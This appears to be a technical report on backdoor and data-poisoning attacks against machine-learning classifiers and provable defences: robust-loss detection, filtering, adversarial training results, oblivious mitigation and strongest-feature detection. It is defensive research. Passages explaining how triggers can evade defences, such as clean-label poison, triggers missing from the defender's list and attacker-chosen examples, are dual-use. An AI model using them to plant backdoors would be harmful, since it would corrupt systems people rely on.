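Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on clean data, so that every clean input lies at least γ from that classifier's boundary. In Theorem 6, Manoj and Blum let the attacker move an input by at most γ. The learner checks whether some weight vector of length at most 1/γ gives every example labeled +1 a score of at least 1 and every example labeled −1 a score of at most −1. Clean data always pass this test. An input's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the classifier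 with margin γ, scaled to length 1/γ, gives every clean input a score of size at least 1.

Poisoned data fail the test because fitting them requires a weight vector w that is longer than the limit. An input x and its patched copy carry opposite labels, so the patch must change the score by at least 2 for both to be classified with a clear margin. For a trigger of length s, w then needs to have length at least 2/s. Since s is at most γ, this length is at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit of 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, the limit is 2, but the backdoor requires a length of at least 4. The same argument applies to any trigger shorter than 2γ.

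On the flat sheet, where γ is 1, the limit is also 1. The clean input (1, 0, 0) requires a first weight of at least 1. Its poisoned copy (1, 0, 0.5), labeled −1, then requires a third weight of −4 or lower, which is far over the limit in magnitude.

The training set will seldom contain both x and its patched copy, so the proof needs a sample large enough to generalize. If w fits all the training data, it also fits nearly all new clean inputs and nearly all new patched ones, so it must fit both the clean and patched versions of some input. The sample size is of order (R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε², where R is the length of the longest clean input. The number of weights does not appear in it. Manoj and Blum require only that the two permitted error rates add up to less than 1, which is slightly too weak because the patched inputs all come from one class. If that class makes up 2 per cent of the data,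 a classifier can get 98 per cent of clean inputs right and still misclassify every input in that class, so the permitted error on clean data has to be somewhat below 2 per cent.

A learner can run this test efficiently by computing the shortest weight vector that fits every example, as a hard-margin support vector machine does, and comparing its length with 1/γ. But the learner has to know the margin γ. Someone who guesses 0.25 when the true margin is 0.5 will allow lengths up to 4 instead of 2, which may be enough for the backdoor. A failed test doesn't prove an attack, since a single accidental labeling mistake can also make the test fail.

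### Robust loss

For other classifiers and patches, Manoj and Blum replace the limit on the weights with a different measure of error. The robust loss of a classifier h on a data set S is

L(h, S) = (1/|S|) · Σ max over permitted patches of 1[h(patch(x)) ≠ y],

where the sum runs over the examples (x, y) in S, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An example counts as an error if any permitted patch makes h get it wrong. The permitted patches include the one that changes nothing, so the robust loss is never lower than the ordinary error.

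Suppose a training set holds two million emails. Of these, 20,000 are spam emails that carry the trigger mark and have the label "not spam", and half of the remaining clean emails are spam. The backdoored filter has a lower ordinary training error than the true labeler h*, because it makes no errors and h* makes 20,000. Under robust loss, h* does better. It still makes 20,000 errors, or 1 per cent, because no permitted patch changes its answer on a clean email. The backdoored filter makes 990,000 errors, or 49.5 per cent, because adding the mark to any clean spam email would let it through.

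### Accept the classifier or reject the data

Theorem 14 turns this difference into a procedure, which Manoj and Blum write out as Algorithm A.1:

1. Find the classifier ĥ in H with the lowest robust loss on the whole training set, poisoned examples included.
2. If that loss is at most 2ε, return ĥ. Otherwise, reject the training set as corrupted.

The clean part of the training set must contain on the order of (VC(L) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. VC(L) is the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which has one function for each classifier in H, indicating whether that classifier makes a robust error on a given labelled example. With this many examples, every classifier's robust loss on the clean sample is within ε of its robust loss on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a linear filter with 100 features, VC(L) is at most 101. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a hidden constant of one,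 the learner needs about 1.04 million clean emails.

Accepting is safe because the errors have nowhere to hide. Let α be the poison fraction and n the size of the training set. An accepted classifier makes at most 2εn robust errors. Even if all of them fall on the (1 − α)n clean examples, its robust loss there is at most

2ε / (1 − α).

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, this is 0.02/0.8, or 2.5 per cent. In a training set of two million emails, 1.6 million are clean and the learner accepts up to 40,000 errors. On new email the robust loss is at most one percentage point higher, or 3.5 per cent. If half of ordinary email is spam, no permitted trigger can get more than 7 per cent of spam past the filter. If only 2 per cent is spam, the bound guarantees nothing, and the learner needs a much smaller ε. The learner doesn't have to know α exactly, because the loss on the clean part is at most 4ε as long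 as at least half the data are clean.

The learner would reject a training set with 20 per cent poison. An acceptable filter would catch at least about 93 per cent of marked spam, but the training set labels 400,000 marked spam emails "not spam". If those emails are a large random sample, the filter would get about 372,000 of them wrong according to their labels, far more than the 40,000 errors allowed. Manoj and Blum prove this result only for a classifier with zero training loss, although their algorithm tolerates a loss of 2ε. The error count above also covers losses up to 2ε.

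The algorithm accepts clean data, because h* has a robust loss of zero there and the minimum can't be higher. It also accepts data with a small amount of poison. The robust loss of h* on a poisoned training set equals α, so the algorithm accepts whenever α is at most 2ε. With the 20,000 marked emails, the lowest robust loss is at most 1 per cent. The returned filter's loss is then at most 1.01 per cent on the clean part and about 2 per cent on new email. The undetected poison does no harm, whereas about 2,080 marked emails were enough to guarantee a backdoor against plain ERM with a 100-word filter.

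For balanced classes and large samples, the learner switches abruptly from accepting training sets to rejecting them as the share of poison rises. With ε = 0.01, it accepts every training set with up to 2 per cent poison and rejects those with more than about 2.2 per cent. An attacker who can't plant a backdoor can therefore still force a rejection, which leaves the learner without a classifier until someone removes the poisoned examples.

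### What the learner has to know and compute

The guarantee covers only the patches on the learner's list. Suppose that on the flat sheet the learner prepares for shifts of up to 0.5 along the third axis, but the attacker uses the shift of 5 along the second axis. The weights (1, −0.9, 0) fit all the clean and poisoned data. Because the third weight is zero, shifts along the third axis don't change the predictions, so the robust loss is zero, the learner accepts, and the backdoor works.

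A longer list of patches doesn't necessarily help, because h* has to resist all of them. Suppose the learner allows for shifts of up to 1.5 in any direction, while |x₁| is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and x₂ evenly between −1 and 1. Half of all clean inputs lie within 1.5 of the true boundary, so h* has a robust loss of 50 per cent even on clean data. No other linear classifier through the origin does better, so the learner rejects every training set. Ordinary labeling mistakes have a similar effect, so a threshold of 2 per cent is too strict if people mislabel 3 per cent of emails.

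Manoj and Blum's definition of a consistent patch does not quite ensure that h* resists all patches at once, because it allows each patch to change the true labels of a set of inputs with probability zero. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, there could be a patch for each input a that moves a to the other class and leaves every other input unchanged. Each patch would meet the definition, but every input would have a patch that flips its label, so the robust loss of h* would be 100 per cent. The theorem needs the stronger condition that, with probability 1, no permitted patch changes the label of a random input. This condition holds if the list of patches is finite or if every patch preserves the true label of every input.

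The robust loss class L must also have a finite VC dimension, which a finite VC(H) does not guarantee. Manoj and Blum cite a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, who constructed classes H for which VC(H) is finite but VC(L) is infinite. A classifier may then resist every patch on the training examples and still fail on new ones. With a finite list of k patches, VC(L) is finite whenever VC(H) is. The robust losses on m examples depend only on the labels that h gives to the km patched inputs, so VC(L) grows at most in proportion to VC(H) · log k.

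Finally, the learner has to find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, which Manoj and Blum note may be intractable. Their example of a favourable case is linear classifiers with additive triggers from a closed, bounded, convex set that contains −η whenever it contains η, such as the set of all shifts up to a given length. VC(L) is then at most d + 1 in d dimensions, and h* is robust to every shift shorter than its margin.

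A learner can efficiently check whether some linear classifier has a robust loss of exactly zero, since that is a convex problem. But if none does, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, even when the only permitted patch changes nothing. An efficient version of Algorithm A.1 can therefore require zero loss, but it would then reject a training set over a few bad labels.

### A trial on handwritten digits

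For neural networks, the usual substitute for minimizing robust loss is adversarial training. At each step, the learner searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed images. Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST with a small convolutional network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a patch may change each pixel by at most 0.3. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, within that limit. The attacker stamped it on images of other digits and labeled them with the target digit.

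With ordinary training, the attack success rate was 100 per cent at every poison fraction from 5 per cent upwards, and the training error stayed at 1 per cent with or without poison. The table gives the results of adversarial training when the target digit was 0.

| Poison fraction | Robust loss, training data | Robust loss, test data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
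| 5% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 5% |

The training loss rises almost exactly as the theory predicts. If the network keeps its loss of 0.09 on clean images and gets every poisoned image wrong, the robust loss should be 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36 at the four nonzero poison fractions. Only the last prediction is clearly below the measured loss, and at that fraction the network also became less robust on test images. The other nine target digits gave similar results, with attack success rates between 3 and 6 per cent at a poison fraction of 30 per cent.

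The trial therefore supports both halves of the theorem, but poisoning is hard to detect from the training loss when the poison fraction is low. Manoj and Blum estimated the loss from 5,000 images, with a sampling error of about 0.02 either way, and 5 per cent poison raised it by only 0.04, from 0.09 to 0.13. A defender also needs to know what loss is normal for clean data. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because networks can reach a low robust loss on it, and on a harder task 0.13 might be an excellent result even without poison.

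The search for the worst change can also miss it, so the measured robust loss may be too low, and a low value does not prove safety. The robust loss is useful for detection only when the learner has tried to minimize it, because an ordinarily trained network had a robust loss of 1.00 even on clean data.

### Does adversarial training expose or hide backdoors in deep networks?

Earlier experiments on deep networks seem to contradict the MNIST trial. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that making a network more robust to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that several later studies generally observed the same for certain types of adversarial attack.

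The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) offers a narrower reading, that robust models tend to pick up the triggers of clean-label poisoning because they rely on different features from ordinary models. Clean-label poisoning lies outside Manoj and Blum's threat model and would also evade their alarm. The true labeler gets a correctly labelled poisoned example right, so the example need not raise the robust loss. Theorem 14's guarantee for accepted classifiers would still hold, but only for triggers on the learner's list.

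The defender's list of possible triggers matters a great deal. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images while varying the kind and size of the changes they trained against. One attack put a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels on 0.5 per cent of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. When the training allowed small changes to every pixel, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at first rose with the size of the changes, and was 100 per cent at a limit of 12/255 per pixel. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70 per cent. The trade-off that Weng and colleagues found therefore appears in this setting, but not for all sizes of change.

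Training against changes that shift pixels to slightly different positions worked much better against the checkerboard, bringing the attack success rate close to zero and leaving accuracy at about 85 per cent. Gao and colleagues suggest that such shifts easily distort a small patch's pattern. This training worked poorly against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, but training against small changes in pixel values worked well. The table compares each method with random changes that reduced accuracy by about as much.

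| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | worst-case pixel shifts | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Checkerboard | random pixel shifts | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Hello Kitty | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Hello Kitty | worst-case changes in pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Hello Kitty | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

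Searching for the worst change is therefore worth the extra computation, as the maximum in the definition of robust loss would suggest. But the theory only partly explains the results, because a checkerboard changes some pixels by far more than 16/255 and so was outside the permitted changes even when the training worked against it. Under the theorem's conditions, having the trigger on the list is sufficient for protection, but these experiments show that it isn't always necessary.

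A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger can train against both kinds of change at once. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this combination cut the average attack success rate from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time and accuracy fell from 76 to 57 per cent. In the journal version of the paper, the researchers conclude that training against common perturbations is effective only for certain trigger patterns. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to data poisoning itself, and reports successful defences against various attacks on image classifiers.

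Making a network more robust to one kind of change does not steadily reduce its vulnerability to other triggers, even if nobody has poisoned it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looks for "natural backdoors", small patterns that happen to make a model assign most images to one class. In ImageNet models adversarially trained against changes of total length 1, the success rate of one such pattern fell to 20 per cent. But in a model trained against changes of length 3, a search found a pattern that worked 60 per cent of the time.

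Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success rates, so their experiments test whether adversarial training prevents a backdoor, not whether a defender could detect one from the training loss. Such detection looks unlikely on CIFAR-10. Even with the mild limit of 4/255, the network misclassified about 13 per cent of unaltered test images, and robust loss can only be higher. If the network ignored the trigger, a poison fraction of 0.5 per cent would add at most half a percentage point to its training loss, too little to stand out.

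## Must a defender find the poisoned examples in order to learn safely?

A learner who rejects a training set as corrupted still needs a classifier. The obvious remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and train on the rest, and Manoj and Blum observe that existing defenses typically do this. To find out whether every defense must do so, they compare two tasks. In both, the training set S mixes a large clean sample with poisoned examples, and the learner knows the list of permitted patches.

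- **Backdoor filtering** (Problem 15): return a subset S′ of S such that minimizing robust loss on S′ gives a classifier whose robust loss on new data is at most about ε.
- **Robust generalization** (Problem 16): return a classifier whose robust loss on new data is at most ε.

Robust loss, as before, includes every error that some permitted patch can cause. Either algorithm may fail with probability δ.

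Whether a subset S′ meets the definition of filtering depends only on the classifier learned from it, so S′ may still contain poison and may lack some clean examples. If only 0.1 per cent of S is poisoned and ε is 1 per cent, a filter can return S unchanged.

### From a filter to a robust learner

A filter in the sense of Problem 15 directly gives a robust learner, since the learner only has to minimize robust loss on the filtered set S′. By Theorem 17, the same conclusion follows from a condition on the training set alone. The filter must keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean examples, and some classifier in H must have robust loss of order ε on S′. The poison fraction α can be up to 1/3, and ε up to 1/10. Algorithm A.2 runs the filter and returns the classifier ĥ with the lowest robust loss on S′.

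The proof follows ĥ's errors from S′ to new data. For simplicity, suppose that its robust loss on S′ is at most ε.

1. At least two thirds of S is clean and the filter keeps at least 90 per cent of that, so the surviving clean examples amount to at least 60 per cent of S. The poison amounts to at most 33 per cent of S. At least 64 per cent of S′ is therefore clean, and even if all of ĥ's errors fall on this part, its robust loss there is at most ε/0.64, or about 1.6ε.
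2. Putting back the deleted clean examples adds at most ε, even if ĥ gets every one of them wrong. Its robust loss on the whole clean sample is then at most 2.6ε.
3. By uniform convergence, the robust loss on new data is at most ε higher, or 3.6ε.

With ε = 0.01, no permitted patch can cause errors on more than 3.6 per cent of new inputs.

Manoj and Blum's proof treats S′ as almost entirely clean. The condition does not state this, but the count above shows that 64 per cent clean is enough. The same steps also work beyond the limit of 1/3, giving about 4.1ε if half of S is poisoned.

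The condition needs both halves. If the filter could discard any number of clean examples, it might delete all the unmarked spam. A classifier that labels everything "not spam" would then have no robust errors on what was left, because the marked spam carries that label too. If the filter only had to keep the clean examples, it could return S unchanged.

### From a robust learner to a filter

Theorem 18 goes the other way. Manoj and Blum start with a learner that produces a robust classifier from poisoned data, by whatever method, and use it to build a filter, Algorithm A.3:

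1. Minimize robust loss on S. If the minimum is at most a constant times ε, return S unchanged.
2. Otherwise, split S at random into two equal halves.
3. Run the robust learner on each half separately.
4. Let each of the two classifiers label the other half, and mark every example where its answer differs from the training label.
5. Delete the marked examples and return the rest.

The filter works because a robust classifier classifies spam carrying the attacker's mark as "spam", while the same example is labeled "not spam" in the training set. This mismatch identifies the example as poisoned.

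Suppose S holds 12,000 emails, of which 1,200 are poisoned, and each classifier has a robust error of 1 per cent. The table gives expected values, assuming the 1 per cent applies equally to clean emails and marked spam.

| | In S | Deleted | Left in S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10,800 | 108 | 10,692 |
| Poisoned | 1,200 | 1,188 | 12 |

The poison fraction falls from 10 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. The true labeler h* makes only 12 robust errors on S′, so the classifier that minimizes robust loss on S′ makes at most 12. Even if all 12 fall on clean emails, and it also gets the 108 deleted clean emails wrong, it errs on 120 of the original 10,800 clean emails, or 1.1 per cent. Its robust loss on new email can exceed this only by the sampling error.

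The figure of 12 survivors depends on how the errors divide between the classes. All the poisoned emails are made from spam. If half of all email is spam, a robust error of 1 per cent overall allows an error of 2 per cent on spam, and about 24 poisoned emails would survive. If only 2 per cent of ordinary email is spam, the classifiers could be wrong about half the spam, and about 600 would survive. Manoj and Blum's proof applies the overall error rate directly to the poisoned examples, so its constants are too small for unbalanced classes.

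Each classifier has to judge the half it was not trained on, because it could have memorized the 600 or so poisoned emails in its own half and followed h* everywhere else. It would then be robust on new email, where those exact messages almost never occur, but it would flag none of the poison it was trained on. The other half is fresh data, so the classifier's error rate there is close to its true error rate. This argument also assumes that the poisoned emails are random marked spam, as they are in Manoj and Blum's model. An attacker who could pick them might choose only emails that the classifiers get wrong.

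The first step of the algorithm handles small amounts of poison. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the proof's bounds on deletions apply only when there are at least about 200 poisoned examples. When there are fewer, the clean sample is so much larger that h* already has a low robust loss on S, and the algorithm can return S unchanged.

For the general case, Manoj and Blum prove that training on the filtered set gives a classifier with robust loss below 6.5ε, with probability at least 1 − 7δ. The learner inside the algorithm already guaranteed ε, so a defender who only wants a safe classifier has no reason to filter and retrain.

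### Why the filter tolerates less poison

Algorithm A.3 needs a learner that tolerates a poison fraction of 2α to filter a training set with poison fraction α, so Theorem 18 allows α only up to 1/6. Theorem 17 turns a filter that tolerates 1/3 poison into a learner that also tolerates 1/3, but using Theorem 18 to turn that learner back into a filter halves the tolerance to 1/6.

The factor of two comes from the random split, which may put more poison in one half than in the other. The proof allows the poison fraction in each half to range from α/2 to 3α/2, and Manoj and Blum round the upper bound up to 2α in the theorem. They call the factor of two a limitation of their analysis, and Manoj repeats this in 2025.

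A real split is much more even. With 1,200 poisoned emails among 12,000, the number in one half has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of about 16, so it will almost always lie between 550 and 650, or 9.2 to 10.8 per cent of that half. A learner that tolerates 11 per cent poison would nearly always be good enough, so the factor can be close to one when there are many poisoned examples.

### Learning can come before finding

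Manoj and Blum conclude that all robust learning algorithms use filtering "at least indirectly". Their Theorem 18 shows that whenever robust learning is possible, filtering in the sense of Problem 15 is possible too. The word "indirectly" matters because the theorem does not show that a robust learner looks for poison while it trains. Algorithm A.3 trains classifiers first and then uses them to find the poison.

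The equivalence also holds for efficient algorithms when robust loss can be minimized efficiently for the class. An efficient filter then gives an efficient robust learner and vice versa, so a proof that one cannot exist rules out the other. But the theorems supply neither algorithm, because each constructs one from the other. Manoj and Blum say that perhaps the most important open problem is to find cases where both filtering and adversarial training are efficient. Linear classifiers are their example of an efficient case, but the efficient method needs a classifier with zero robust loss, and no such classifier exists if the 12 surviving emails contradict the clean ones.

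If computing time is no obstacle, a robust learner that needs no filter often exists under Manoj and Blum's assumptions. The argument below is this report's own check, not a published theorem. Suppose that half of the 10,800 clean emails are spam. A classifier that passes a share p of marked spam makes about 1,200p fewer errors than h* on the poisoned emails, because it agrees with their labels. But it makes at least about 5,400p more robust errors on the clean spam, because adding the mark would get those emails through. The classifier with the lowest robust loss on the unfiltered training set must therefore have p close to zero, apart from sampling error.

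Minimizing robust loss is generally enough to learn safely as long as clean examples of the attacked class clearly outnumber the poisoned ones. With balanced classes, this means a poison fraction below 1/3. In the MNIST trial, adversarial training still blocked nearly all attacks at a poison fraction of 30 per cent, which is consistent with this prediction.

The argument fails if spam is rare. If only 2 per cent of the clean emails are spam, there are 216 clean spam emails and 1,200 poisoned ones, so the backdoored classifier has the lower robust loss. The argument also fails if the attacker can choose which emails to poison. The attacker could take all 1,200 from a kind of spam with only 100 clean examples. A classifier that lets that kind through when it carries the mark would then avoid 1,200 errors and add only 100. In both cases the learner needs some other way to reduce the influence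 of the poisoned emails.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

All of this assumes that the defender has the training set. A tax office that buys a fraud detector from an outside company may receive only the finished model. It may also be unable to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

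Their main tool, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. It computes the answer to a chosen question from the answers to random questions. Suppose the correct function f multiplies a whole number x between 0 and 100 by an unknown constant and takes the remainder after division by 101. This function is linear, so for every r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

where all sums and differences are also remainders after division by 101.

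Suppose a developer supplies a model that is right on 100 of the 101 inputs but gives a false answer at x = 7. To find f(7), a defender can draw r at random, query the model at 7 + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. An attacker who chooses the input x still cannot predict r. Each queried input, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either one is 7 is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. If the defender repeats this 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below 3 in 100 million.

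The defender never checks the model for a backdoor and follows the same procedure whether or not the model has one. The defender needs only the model's outputs, not its code or weights.

Randomized smoothing, a common defense against adversarial examples, also combines a model's outputs at several inputs, but these all lie near the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt that whole neighborhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Random self-reduction instead spreads its queries over the entire input distribution, and an accurate model must be correct on nearly all of it.

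### Linear functions of real numbers

The subtraction trick does not work directly for real-valued inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a convex body, such as a ball, and r is a random point in it. The difference x − r may lie outside the body, and even when it lies inside, its distribution depends on x, which the attacker chose.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, query the model at both, and extend the line through the two outputs to x. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the correct function is 2x + 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and a backdoored model outputs 50 at x = 0. At 0.6 and 0.9 the model correctly outputs 2.2 and 2.8. The line through these values has slope 2 and equals 1 at x = 0, which is the correct value.

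The hard part is choosing the points so that each one, taken alone, is spread evenly over the body. The defender can draw the first point u evenly from the body, but cannot draw the second evenly from the line segment from x through u to the boundary. If x is the center of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, half of the points drawn that way would lie within distance 1/2 of the center, a region with only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that region without affecting the model's measured accuracy. The second point's distance r from the center must instead have the density n·r^(n−1), which strongly favors points near the surface. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lemma that gives the right density for any convex body and any x.

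Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model gives 2.21 and 2.79 in the example above, each off by 0.01, the answer at zero becomes 1.05, which is off by 0.05. In high dimensions both points usually lie far from x and close together, so the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. For an answer within δ of the ideal one, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the ideal on nearly all inputs. With 100 features and δ = 0.1, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 0.00005.

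The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median, so a few corrupted values do no harm. The number of repetitions depends on the allowed chance of failure but not on n, and the method uses no labelled examples. Fitting a linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n.

The attacker can still push the answer in either direction by up to the error δ. If the noise in the true labels is independent of the attacker, the defender can use some labelled examples to estimate this bias and subtract it. The answer is then right on average, and the error grows only like n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two, but the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. With 100 features and degree 2, this factor is 160,000, up to a constant.

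### Building a whole clean model

These methods are examples of local mitigation, which produces a safe answer for one input at a time. Global mitigation produces a complete new model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for certain functions of n features, each equal to +1 or −1.

Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the features. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least τ. Suppose that a τ-heavy function h and the supplied model each fit the true labels with a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Every weight in the model is then within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in h.

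With τ = 0.3, parities that h uses have a weight of at least 0.2 in the supplied model, and all others have at most 0.1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's large weights by querying it, can therefore list exactly the parities that h uses. The list is the same for any model accurate enough to pass the defender's test, even if the attacker chose the model maliciously.

The defender then discards the supplied model's weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples. The new model depends on the supplied one only through the list, which the attacker could not influence. Goldwasser and colleagues define a defence as secure if, whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, the output model has almost the same distribution as one from a clean source that the defender has specified. Their definition does not require the output model to label every input correctly.

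The method can take much less computation than learning from scratch. It runs in polynomial time for functions that depend on only log₂ n of the n features, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone. But the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. These functions are τ-heavy with τ = 2/n, and for +1/−1 labels the permitted error rate is (τ/12)². With 100 features, that allows one mistake per 360,000 inputs.

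### What the method assumes about the true labels

The defender can check that the model meets the accuracy requirement by testing it on random labelled examples, but has to trust that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or τ-heavy function and that the inputs follow a known, uniform distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as a security assumption, and their guarantee no longer holds if it is false.

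Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A defender with clean labelled examples could always ignore the supplied model and train a new one, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman showing that, when learning must work under every distribution, querying the labeling function has essentially no advantage over using random examples. They also consider labels with no pattern, where the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. A defender who makes q queries and draws k examples could then do as well with a number of random examples proportional to q + k.

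Real data seldom meet the assumption of a uniform distribution. For a spam filter whose features record whether each word occurs in an email, it would mean that every word appears in half of all emails, independently of the others. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models.

### A training set or a finished model

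The two results do not contradict each other, because their defenders have different information. Manoj and Blum's learner has a list of possible triggers and a training set that contains poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues' defender has a finished model, which can come from any source, including honest training on poisoned data. This defender needs no list of triggers but relies on knowledge about the true labels.

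The assumption of evenly spread inputs also excludes the setting where Manoj and Blum's attacks are easiest. When all clean data lie on a plane, the trigger moves an input off that plane. A line from that input through a point on the plane meets the plane only once, so the defender cannot get the two reliable values needed to extrapolate along the line. Clean data don't show how the true function behaves off the plane, so random self-reduction cannot recover its value there.

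When both approaches apply, a method that removes a backdoor without detecting the poisoned examples can also help detect them. Suppose a defender trains an ordinary model on each half of a poisoned training set and uses a local mitigator to answer every question. If the answers stay correct on marked inputs, the combination is a robust learner, and Algorithm A.3 can use it to identify the poisoned examples. A defender with only a finished model has no training examples to check, but can still compare the model's answer on a suspicious input with the mitigated answer. This can show that the model is wrong on that input, but not that anyone planted the error.

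## Can poisoned examples be found when the trigger is unknown?

Manoj and Blum's filter needs a list of possible triggers. Without one, a defender has only the training set. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that the training set alone is not enough to find the poisoned examples, because a planted trigger can look exactly like a natural feature that predicts a label.

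Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and left the label "cat" unchanged. Models trained on this collection then tended to answer "cat" for other photographs with an added hat. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and every label is correct. A tennis ball works as a trigger without any tampering with the training data. ImageNet has a tennis-ball class, so adding a ball to a photograph of something else can change the model's answer.

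The same ambiguity can arise in spam filtering. Suppose 50 legitimate invoices in a training set contain the phrase "ref 7731". A supplier may print that phrase on its invoices, or an attacker may have added it so that spam containing it would later get past the filter. The training set is identical in both cases, so any detection method that looks only at the training set must either keep the emails in both cases or delete them in both.

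A method for finding poison must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defenses by their assumptions and explain why each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defense can make them overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | A hat is neither |
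| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label poison can improve it |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many real tasks also depend on rare features |

Defenses based on the last assumption can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but they remain accurate only if that size is small.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

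Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing the phrase "ref 7731". To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples that have the feature but were left out of the subset, when the subset contains exactly k examples with the feature. The margin is the network's score for an example's training label minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's strength is

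s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example with the feature raises the margin on the others.

A successful backdoor must be strong in this sense for at least some k. The model seldom gives marked inputs the target label when trained without poisoned examples, but usually does when trained with all p of them, so g(0) is low and g(p) is high. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defense to single out the planted one. A defender may disagree, because if tennis balls are the strongest feature, deleting photographs of them reduces accuracy and leaves the attacker's backdoor in place.

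Measuring the strength of every possible feature directly would be hopeless, so the method uses a datamodel. This is a linear formula that predicts the margin on one example by adding up a weight for each training example in the subset. The strength of a feature is then approximately

average over examples z with the feature of (mean weight on z of examples with the feature − mean weight on z of examples without it).

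Suppose that 10 of 1,000 emails are poisoned, that each poisoned email adds 0.3 to the margin on every other poisoned email, and that all other weights are zero. The ten poisoned emails have a strength of 9 × 0.3/10, or 0.27. Ten clean emails have a strength of zero, and a group of nine poisoned emails and one clean one has a strength of about 0.22. The defender can therefore find the poisoned emails by searching for the group of ten with the greatest strength.

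Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this search recovers exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples by more than

2pC · √e · n^(1/4),

where e bounds the datamodel's mean squared error, n is the size of the training set and C is a constant. The factor p appears to be unnecessary, because the proof compares sums over p examples, and the gap between two sums is p times the gap between the averages. The condition is still demanding. If any group of examples can count as a feature, the closest rival to the poisoned set is the same set with one clean example swapped in. That rival is 20 per cent weaker when there are 10 poisoned examples, but only about 0.2 per cent weaker when there are 1,000. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest restricting attention to "valid" features, but the search would then have to respect the same restriction.

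The exact search is also NP-hard, and the defender does not know p, so the researchers approximate it. They try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120 and improve random groups by swapping examples in and out. They then delete the examples that appear most often in the resulting groups, giving smaller groups more weight. The guarantee does not cover this approximation.

They tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded between 16 and 99 per cent of the time. After they deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the training set (20 per cent in one test) and retrained, all eight success rates were between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, from about 87 per cent.

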